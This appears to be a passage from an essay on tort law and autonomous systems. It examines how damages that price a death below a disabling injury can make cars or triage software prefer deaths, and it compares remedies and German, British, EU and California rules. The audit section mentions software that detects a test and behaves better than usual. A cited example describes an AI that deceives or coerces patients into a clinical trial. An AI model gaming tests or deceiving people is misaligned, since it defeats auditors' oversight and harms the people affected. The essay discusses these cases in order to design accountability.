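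In the swerve case, the principle could remove liability for the death. At ordinary award levels, choosing A adds $2,000 of risk and avoids $10,000, so after the offset the deployer owes nothing. If the court instead valued the death at $14m and the injury at $8.4m, A would add a net $5,600 of risk, and the deployer would owe $5.6m for each death. The deployer would owe nothing for B if the court considered it the reasonable choice, so the planner would choose B. The offset therefore helps only if the court first corrects the values of the two harms.

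In the rare-disaster example, X causes $10,000 of expected harm a year and Y would have caused $5,000, so the offset halves the damages for a disaster to $500m. A deployer with only $50m pays $50m with or without the offset. If a court would find X negligent and Y reasonable, choosing Y saves the deployer $500 a year in either case, so it would still choose X if Y cost $600 a year more to run.

Porat expects resistance from people who think an injurer should pay for the victim's whole loss. The patient with the $50,000 injury would collect only $10,000, even though the other treatment would almost certainly have left them unharmed. The objection is stronger when the avoided risk was to someone else. If a driver speeds a wounded passenger to hospital and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's award would shrink because the passenger benefited. As a compromise, Porat suggests applying the offset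 only when both risks fall on the same person. That would cover a program choosing between two treatments for one patient, but not most swerves.

The avoided risk is also hard to measure, as Shmueli argues in *Offsetting Risks in Tort Law* (2009). Porat and Posner accept in *Offsetting Benefits* that measurement problems justify refusing a deduction in many cases. Autonomous systems might make measurement easier, because a planner can store its estimate of each risk when it chooses. But a deployer that received credit for avoided risks would benefit from software that overestimated them.

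### Making injurers pay for reasonable risks

Under negligence, people hurt by careful conduct usually bear the loss themselves. Weil argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that this encourages too much risky activity. A driver who obeys every rule has no legal reason to skip an unimportant trip. The driver also has little reason to choose a small car over a heavy one that is more likely to kill a pedestrian, because courts expect much the same precautions from drivers of both.

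Suppose a delivery company earns $3,000 more a year from a heavy van than from a light one, but the heavy van causes an extra $5,000 of expected harm through pedestrian deaths, even when the software drives carefully. Under negligence, the company owes nothing and buys the heavy van. Under strict liability with damages equal to the harm, it buys the light one. But if courts award $2m for a death instead of the full $14m, the heavy van adds only about $700 in expected liability, so the company buys it.

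Weil also shows how small errors by courts can weaken negligence liability. A $900 precaution that removes a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 injury prevents $1,000 of expected harm. A company that cares only about cost will take the precaution only if it expects to be liable more than 90 percent of the time when it skips it and someone is hurt. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court does not have to judge the precaution.

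Under strict liability, however, a court in the two-manoeuvre example can no longer make B cheaper by ruling that B was the reasonable swerve. Because of this disadvantage, a legislature that adopts strict liability has more need to correct the awards.

Weil doesn't recommend strict liability for everything, because victims also affect the risk. He would keep negligence for injuries between parties who deal with each other voluntarily, such as a hospital and its patients. For harm to outsiders when neither side was careless, he proposes comparative causal responsibility, a rule meant to give both sides a reason to reduce the risk.

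*Liability for Robots* (2021) instead proposes that a careless operator or victim bear the cost of an accident, and that the manufacturer pay when neither was careless. This "manufacturer residual liability" would give the manufacturer a reason to keep improving its product even where ordinary product liability no longer applied. For example, a court might not call a car defective because its software lacked data showing that a particular road was unusually slippery. If the manufacturer had to pay anyway, it might develop cars that detect such places and send alerts to one another.

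The proposal deliberately excludes choices between harms, such as a robot surgeon's choice between a high chance of death and a lower one that would probably leave the patient with a very poor quality of life. *Liability for Robots* argues that courts could treat a morally wrong choice as grounds for liability, or that regulators could require a particular approach. Without such a correction, the manufacturer would pay $2,000 for A and $10,000 for B whenever nobody was careless. Hitting the five teenagers in Casey's example could also cost the manufacturer little again, because a court might find them careless and leave them to bear their own losses.

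### Requiring insurance or minimum assets

Minimum assets and compulsory insurance, the two remedies in Shavell's earlier work, correct the rare-disaster example only if the required amount is high enough:

| Assets or cover required | Expected liability for X | Expected liability for Y | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $500 | $5,000 | X |
| $250m | $2,500 | $5,000 | X |
| $500m | $5,000 | $5,000 | Equal |
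| $1bn | $10,000 | $5,000 | Y |

Even $1bn of cover would not help if a statute still limited liability to $50m, since the insurer would never have to pay more than that.

Insurance also works only if the insurer can tell the designs apart. With 1,000 companies using X, one disaster a century would give insurers almost no claims data. An insurer that could not distinguish X from Y might charge $7,500 for either, and the deployer would have no reason to choose Y. The insurer could inspect the software instead of relying on claims data, but shifting losses onto victims might be cheaper for it than reducing them.

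Requiring companies to hold more assets can even bring back a price inversion. A company with only $1m treats A and B alike, because either award would take everything it has. If a law requires it to hold $10m, it can pay either award in full, and A, the death, costs it a fifth as much as B. The requirement gives the company more reason to prevent both harms, but also a financial reason to prefer the death.

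A company might be unable to buy $1bn of cover at any price. That may mean the activity is too dangerous to allow, but insurers may also refuse because the technology is new and they cannot estimate the risk. A strict requirement could then keep a safe design off the market.

An industry fund could compensate victims who would get nothing from lawsuits or insurance. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose guarantee schemes modelled on those that protect customers when financial firms fail. The schemes would pay when a lawsuit was too expensive or was unlikely to succeed because nobody could have foreseen the harm. The effect on safety would depend on how much each company contributed. If every company contributed the same amount, choosing X would cost no more than choosing Y. If contributions rose with each company's estimated risk, they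 would work like a charge for that risk.

### Charging before the disaster

A charge for risk would make a company pay for the danger it creates whether or not anyone is hurt. The deployer would owe $10,000 a year for design X and $5,000 for Y, so it would choose Y. Even a company with $50m can afford $10,000 a year, so low assets would no longer distort the choice.

Weil compares such a charge to a carbon tax, which makes polluters pay for the expected damage from their emissions. He thinks a universal version would be impractical for ordinary accidents and that strict liability is a decent approximation. The charge might be more practical for a large fleet. The state could use the fleet's records to charge for the added risk each time a car drove closer to a cyclist. That charge would be 14 cents if each death is valued at $14m.

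Rare disasters are much harder to price, so the charge would be least reliable for the risks that liability handles worst. If officials thought X's chance of failure was 1 in 300,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, they would charge about $3,300, and the deployer would choose X.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to "pull forward" liability for disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible. The company would pay for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller, related accident occurs.

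Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. If training and deploying the system had also created a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction, the company would owe punitive damages equal to a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. Courts would divide the total between cases with the formula

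S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

where S is the punitive award in one case and N is the total expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the expected compensation for all the harm that courts can deal with. E_P measures how far the precautions that would have prevented this injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of that measure across all such injuries. A plaintiff therefore receives more when the accident is closely related to the catastrophe.

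Suppose the flaw that could make X cause a disaster also gives it a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $20,000 accident. Expected harm from the small accidents is $200 a year. If the company can pay only $50m of the $1bn, the expected harm it escapes paying for is $9,500 a year. Taking the small accidents as the compensable harm and setting the last fraction to 1, the punitive award is

$9,500 × $20,000 / $200 = $950,000

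The company pays this about once a century, or $9,500 a year on average. Its total expected liability for X is now $10,200, compared with $5,000 for Y, so it chooses Y.

In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that a company might prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. He replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely each accident is related to the catastrophe. The formula also offers some protection by itself, because if the company halved the number of small accidents but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the award for each would double to $1.9m and the average punitive cost would still be $9,500. But if the company prevented every small accident, it would pay no punitive damages.

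The same difficulty arises when a dangerous system never causes a smaller accident first, because Weil's approach would then have no accident to attach the charge to. The Institute for Law & AI also acknowledges this limit. Even after an accident, American courts might reject the $950,000 award, because it is nearly 48 times the $20,000 in compensation and the US Supreme Court requires punitive damages to be proportionate to the harm.

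Juries would also need an estimate of N. Weil suggests that researchers list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether the system is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. Adding up the expected harms would give a minimum, because the list might be incomplete. The estimate should reflect only what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.

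By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), Weil's framework combined these punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance would cover the largest harms that insurers can bear, and punitive damages would address the rest.

Legislative proposals have been more limited. A 2025 Rhode Island bill that Weil supported would have made AI developers liable for injuries to people who weren't using the system (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025). A developer could escape liability if the user had acted carelessly or intentionally caused the harm, or if the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. The second defence could excuse either swerve, since a court might forgive a human driver for choosing A or B in an emergency. In February 2026, Rhode Island legislators introduced another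 bill on AI injuries, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026).

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI systems. The institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller companies. The bill takes the opposite approach to the failed Illinois proposal. But strict liability alone cannot make a company with $50m pay the full damages from a $1bn disaster.

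### Comparing the designs

No single change to damages cheaply removes the distortion in both examples. A legislature could combine a top-up charge with compulsory insurance of $1bn and no liability cap below that amount. A would then cost $14,000 and B $10,000, while X would cost $10,000 a year and Y $5,000. The state would still have to monitor settlements, and insurers would have to recognise X as the more dangerous design.

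| Design | Inverted prices | Unequal victims | Binding caps or low assets | Administrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same multiplier for every award | No change in ranking | No change in ranking | No help; can make the choice worse | Low |
| Multiplier based on escaped liability | Corrects only for missing lawsuits | Corrects only for differences in who sues | No help | High: officials must estimate unreported harm |
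| Top-up paid to a public fund | Corrects them if officials value the death above the injury | Equalises deaths; equalises injuries only up to the official value | Can override a legal cap but not low assets | Moderate: the state must monitor settlements |
| Strict liability to the state | Corrects them only if the state changes the amounts | Same | No help with low assets | Low for recorded crashes, high elsewhere |
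| Credit for offsetting risks | Can make them worse unless courts revalue the harms | No help | No help | High: courts must estimate both risks |
| Strict liability for reasonable risks | No help with ordinary damages | No help | No help | Lower per case than negligence, but more claims |
| Manufacturer residual liability | No help with ordinary damages | Careless victims may remain cheap | No help | Moderate: courts must still judge carelessness |
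| Compulsory insurance or minimum assets | Can bring them back | No help | Corrects low assets if the requirement is high enough, but not a legal cap | Moderate: insurers must assess rare risks |
| Charge for risk in advance | Corrects them if officials use suitable values | Corrects them if officials use one value for everyone | Corrects both if the estimates are good | Very high, except where records are detailed |
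| Weil's punitive damages | Not designed for them | Not designed for them | Corrects low assets if smaller accidents come first | Very high: juries must estimate the risk of catastrophe |

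## Can the law forbid a deployer from treating damages as prices?

Higher damages for a death still leave a deployer free to cause it and pay. The law could instead forbid that choice, so that paying afterwards would not make it acceptable. Geistfeld (2011) argues in *The Principle of Misalignment* that American negligence law already does this.

A court in a negligence case values harm once to decide how much care the defendant owed and again to decide how much the victim receives. Under Porat's alignment principle, the two values would be equal. Geistfeld objects that a company could then fully comply with the law by skipping a precaution and paying the damages. He thinks courts value bodily harm more highly when they set the standard of care than when they award damages. The standard of care includes the risk of death, even though most states allow no damages for the victim's loss of life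 itself.

Jury verdicts in New York City between 1984 and 1993 averaged over $1m for a death, over $3m for brain damage and over $500,000 for a herniated disc. Few people would consider a herniated disc half as bad as death, so the awards are a poor guide to how much care each harm deserves.

Courts have long preferred to prevent injuries that money cannot repair. If someone threatens to destroy a unique piece of property, a court can order them not to. But courts can't prohibit every activity that might kill someone, because that would ban driving. According to Geistfeld, they instead require reasonable care, and damages are a fallback for when someone fails to take it.

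Geistfeld admits that judges rarely discuss this principle openly, so the principle is his interpretation of their decisions. He cites a survey of 89 judges, most of whom demanded more care when an activity threatened serious injury than when it threatened property, even though the costs and benefits were otherwise identical. The survey supports his interpretation for bodily harm in general, but it doesn't show how judges would rank a death against a disabling injury.

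His argument also covers differences in income. A company that takes less care around poor people because their injuries cost less in damages has broken the same duty as one that ignores deaths because they cost it little. In the two-district example, the argument would apply to a company whose vans drove carelessly fast in the poorer district. It fits less well if the vans drive equally carefully everywhere but all go through that district, because a court would have to find the choice of route itself careless.

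### Proving that the car chose the wrong harm

In the two-manoeuvre example, the family of someone killed by manoeuvre A would argue that a reasonable company would have programmed the car to choose B. The company could reply that the car faced an emergency and had to endanger somebody. That excuse is weaker for a company than for a human driver, because the company's engineers set the weights long before the crash.

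The family could also claim that the software was a defective product. In many states, they would have to identify a reasonable alternative design, which here could be the same software with a heavier weight on death. An expert could simulate the crash with the original weights, to check that the car chose A, and then with the new ones. If the car now chose B, that would be evidence that an available design would have spared the victim. The company would answer that this design only moves the danger to somebody else, so the court would still have to decide which harm was worse.

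The family would still receive $2m if it won. B would be cheaper if courts always blamed the company for A and never for B, but courts make mistakes. Suppose families win after 40 percent of the deaths from A, because the software is hard to examine, and victims win after 10 percent of the injuries from B, even though B was the right choice. Expected liability is then $800 for A and $1,000 for B, so the company still chooses A. B becomes cheaper only if courts blame the company for A more than five times as often as for B.

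Punitive damages could make up the difference if the company acted knowingly. According to Geistfeld, virtually every state reserves them for serious misconduct committed with a bad state of mind, which can include deliberately choosing to pay compensation rather than take reasonable care. The California appeal court that upheld punitive damages against Ford in *Grimshaw* worried that manufacturers might otherwise treat compensation as a cost of doing business. An email telling engineers to weight deaths at $2m because courts award that much would be powerful evidence that the company acted knowingly, but a weight taken from an insurer's price list might not be.

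Suppose the company pays compensation for every harm, and a death costs it $8m less than a disabling injury. If families could prove a knowing choice after half of all deaths, punitive damages of $16m in each proven case, or eight times the compensation, would cancel the saving. If they could prove it after only one death in 20, the award would have to be $160m, or 80 times the compensation, and courts would probably reduce it as disproportionate.

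Some states do not allow punitive damages for wrongful death. In those states, Geistfeld relies on the threat of prosecution for criminally negligent homicide to deter companies. But most crimes of this kind require more than ordinary carelessness, such as an especially large risk or a defendant who knew about it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of death might not seem especially large when the alternative was an equal chance of a disabling injury, so prosecutors would probably need proof that people at the company knew the car would choose deaths to save money. Even then, a jury might not convict. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto in 1978, and the jury acquitted the company.

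### Prices and sanctions

Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) defines a price as money paid for doing what is permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. A parking meter charges a price, while a fine for blocking a fire exit is a sanction. According to a summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation* (1985), a price usually rises gradually, so people respond to changes in its size. A sanction jumps as soon as someone crosses the legal line and is typically large enough to keep most people on the right side of it. Moving the line therefore changes their behaviour more than a moderate change in the penalty does.

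Cooter classifies strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction. In the two-manoeuvre example, however, negligence is a weak sanction. Even if courts always find the company negligent for A and never for B, choosing A over B adds only $2,000 to its expected liability. If B does $3,000 more damage to the car, the company saves $1,000 by choosing A. With the death valued at $14m and the injury at $8.4m, B is still better for society by $2,600.

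Cooter recommends sanctions when officials know how people should behave but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know the best behaviour. Most people would agree that a car should risk an injury rather than an equally likely death, even if they disagree about whether a death is worth $7m or $14m. That agreement favours a sanction, but nobody could write down the right distance from a cyclist for every street and speed, so a price may work better there.

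A rule might also suit the rare-disaster example. Officials must know design X's exact chance of failure to set an accurate charge for it, but they can justify banning it in favour of Y if they know only that the chance is above 1 in 200,000 a year, the level above which X does more expected harm than Y. A ban also works on a company with only $50m, if officials enforce it before the disaster.

### What German law forbids

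Germany has gone further than most countries in regulating the choice between harms. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) proposed 20 rules to the transport ministry. The rules give human life "top priority" and say cars should damage property rather than injure people. They also prohibit any distinction based on "personal features" such as age, gender or physical condition.

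The Ethics Commission suggested that programming a car to prefer injury to death could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which can be in everyone's interest beforehand even though it may harm a few people nobody can yet identify. This reasoning supports choosing B in the two-manoeuvre example if everyone is equally likely to be the person at risk in either swerve. It gives less support to a car that protects its passengers from death by regularly exposing cyclists to disabling injuries.

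The members rejected sacrificing one person to save several others, but could not fully agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them.

The government adopted a plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021, parliament added provisions on driverless vehicles to the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one life or another, it must apply "no further weighting" based on personal characteristics.

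These clauses settle some of the choices in earlier examples but not others:

| Choice | What the statute appears to require |
|---|---|
| A death or an equally likely disabling injury | Risk the injury |
| A death or a much more likely disabling injury | Unclear, because the statute sets no rate of exchange |
| The death of a high earner or a low earner | Ignore income |
| The death of a child or a person of 75 | Ignore age |
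| Five teenagers who ran into the road or one passenger | Unclear |
| A rider with a helmet or one without | Unclear |
| Routes through a richer or a poorer district | Probably nothing, because planning a route is not an unavoidable emergency |

In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022), Kriebitz, Max and former commission member Lütge criticise the statute for not defining "personal characteristic", which leaves it unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone who obeys the law. They also want a clear statement on whether the number of victims matters. Banning certain reasons for choosing a victim doesn't settle how to choose, and they think the public sector should decide that because companies lack the moral legitimacy.

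The ban on personal characteristics would not remove the price inversion by itself. A planner that priced every death at $2m and every disabling injury at $10m would treat all victims alike, so it would comply. The clause that puts life first does rule out A.

### Rules in Britain, the EU and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Because this standard covers overall safety, a fleet could meet it while consistently choosing deaths over injuries, if it crashed rarely enough. The standard also gives little guidance on the two manoeuvres, because a careful driver in an emergency swerves by reflex. The Act may still help with enforcement, because it makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false or misleading safety information.

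The EU's new product liability directive could make the weights easier to obtain in court. Once a claimant, such as the family of someone killed by A, has made a plausible case, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive doesn't specify what the weights should be.

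A California law in force since January 2025 comes closer to regulating how a claims agent decides. Software that health insurers use to review treatments must base its decisions on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. But the law restricts the information the software uses more than the goal it is designed to meet. A program that reads only medical records could still have learned from past payouts which refusals cost the insurer least. State insurance law also generally doesn't cover employers that pay their workers' health claims themselves.

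### Disclosure and logs

A regulator could require companies to disclose what their systems optimise. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that describes a system's goal, its reward, its known failure modes and the tests it has passed. Designers would also list the rewards they considered and rejected, and record every later change. Outsiders could then audit these choices, and victims could challenge them in court.

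If a planner has explicit weights, the report could list them. Other rewards are harder to interpret. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that designers can express the same reward in several ways and can't realistically describe them all. A report on a triage program might truthfully state that the program minimises "total episode cost" without mentioning that this includes payouts for deaths.

Publication also carries a security risk. Kriebitz and colleagues warn that openness about a car's systems can help hackers. A company could avoid some of that risk by giving the weights to a regulator in confidence.

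Logs can show what a system does in practice. Under the German statute, the keeper of a driverless car must store data including its position, speed, acceleration and software version when the car has an accident or near-accident or swerves unexpectedly. People with a legal claim after an accident can demand the data they need. Recording near-accidents is especially useful because they rarely lead to lawsuits.

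But the list doesn't include the manoeuvres that the car considered and rejected, or the risks it estimated for each. With those figures, an investigator could work out limits on the weights. Let w_D and w_I be the weights on death and injury, and p_D and p_I their estimated probabilities. If the two swerves are otherwise equal and the car chooses to risk the death, then

w_D × p_D ≤ w_I × p_I

so the weight on injury must be at least p_D/p_I times the weight on death. If the car still chooses A when the death is four times as likely as the injury, it gives the injury at least four times the weight of the death.

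### An audit that changes one fact at a time

An auditor can also look for these preferences before anyone is hurt. Here is how an audit of a delivery company's vans might work, using the illustrative figures from earlier examples:

1. The auditor obtains the software that the vans now use and checks its version against their logs.
2. The auditor builds 2,000 simulated street scenes with pedestrians and runs each one twice without changing anything, to measure how much the van's behaviour varies by chance. Suppose its average speed differs by 0.5 km/h between the two runs.
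3. The auditor runs the scenes again after changing only the average household income in the van's map from $120,000 to $40,000. A van that ignores income should drive at about the same speed. The cost-minimising van in the two-district example would speed up from 40 to about 49 km/h.
4. The auditor then sets up the choice between A and B with equal chances of harm and gradually raises the chance of death until the van switches to B. A planner that minimises expected liability switches when the death is five times as likely as the injury.
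5. Finally, the auditor changes the legal setting to a state with a $0.25m cap on noneconomic damages and repeats the fourth step. The cost-minimising planner now switches at 8.25 times. If nothing else in the scene has changed, the damages must have affected the choice.
6. The auditor repeats the whole test after every major software update.

The fifth step works only if the software looks up legal costs while it is running. A neural network trained on past payouts has no legal-cost setting to change. The auditor can still find the point where the network switches from A to B, but can't tell whether damages determined that point. To find out, the company could train two copies on the same cases, one with payouts from before the cap and one with payouts from after it. That might be affordable for a small triage program but very expensive for a large driving model.

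A rule about results is therefore easier to enforce than a rule about reasons. If the law required a car to choose B at equal odds, the fourth step would expose a violation even if nobody could interpret the network. An auditor would have to establish where the car's preference came from if the law only prohibited using damages as weights.

The same distinction matters for court orders. Lemley and Casey observe that robots can't obey an order until someone translates it into code, which is especially hard when nobody understands how a system makes decisions. If a judge told a company to stop its network from "treating deaths as cheap," the engineers wouldn't know what to change. If the judge instead ordered the company to keep the vans off the road until they passed the fourth step, the engineers could test whether the vans were ready.

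An audit that changes only household income could miss a van that ignores income but drives faster near older parked cars, which are more common in poor districts. The auditor could change the parked cars as well, but would need to check that the replacements did not block more or less of the van's view. Software might also detect a test and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Replaying scenes recorded on real roads would make the test harder to detect.

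### When a prohibition does harm

Strict priorities can have terrible results when the harms have very different probabilities. Suppose a car must always minimize the risk of death before considering injuries. It would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disabling injury to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of a death. Over 100 million such choices, it would prevent about one death and cause about 100,000 disabling injuries.

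A rule that puts people before property can fail too. The Ethics Commission's examples are a crash that makes a tanker spill its oil and one that cuts off a large city's electricity. Either might count as property damage at first but injure many people later. The commission adopted the rule anyway, because it thought a simple rule that engineers could implement would prevent more accidents than a better one they could not yet build.

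Prohibitions may also conflict. If a car must never increase anyone's risk of death, but swerving and braking would both do so, it has no permitted action. Under the German statute, a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example because the road is blocked, must stop in a safe place, suggest a manoeuvre and wait for a human supervisor to approve it. A car half a second from a crash cannot wait for approval, so its programmer must rank or weight the rules, and the law must decide which rankings or weights are acceptable.

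A prohibition could also discourage companies from finding out what their systems do. If a company tests its car and discovers that the car chooses A, plaintiffs could use the report as evidence for punitive damages, while a company that never checks may look merely careless. Jurors' hostility to cost-benefit memos already gives companies a reason not to put such analyses in writing, and a ban would strengthen that reason.

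A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every company to measure and report the point at which its system switches from risking a death to risking an injury, so that not knowing it would itself be a violation. The regulator could also give companies a short period to correct a bad result before penalties apply, so that they would gain more from finding the problem than from hiding it.
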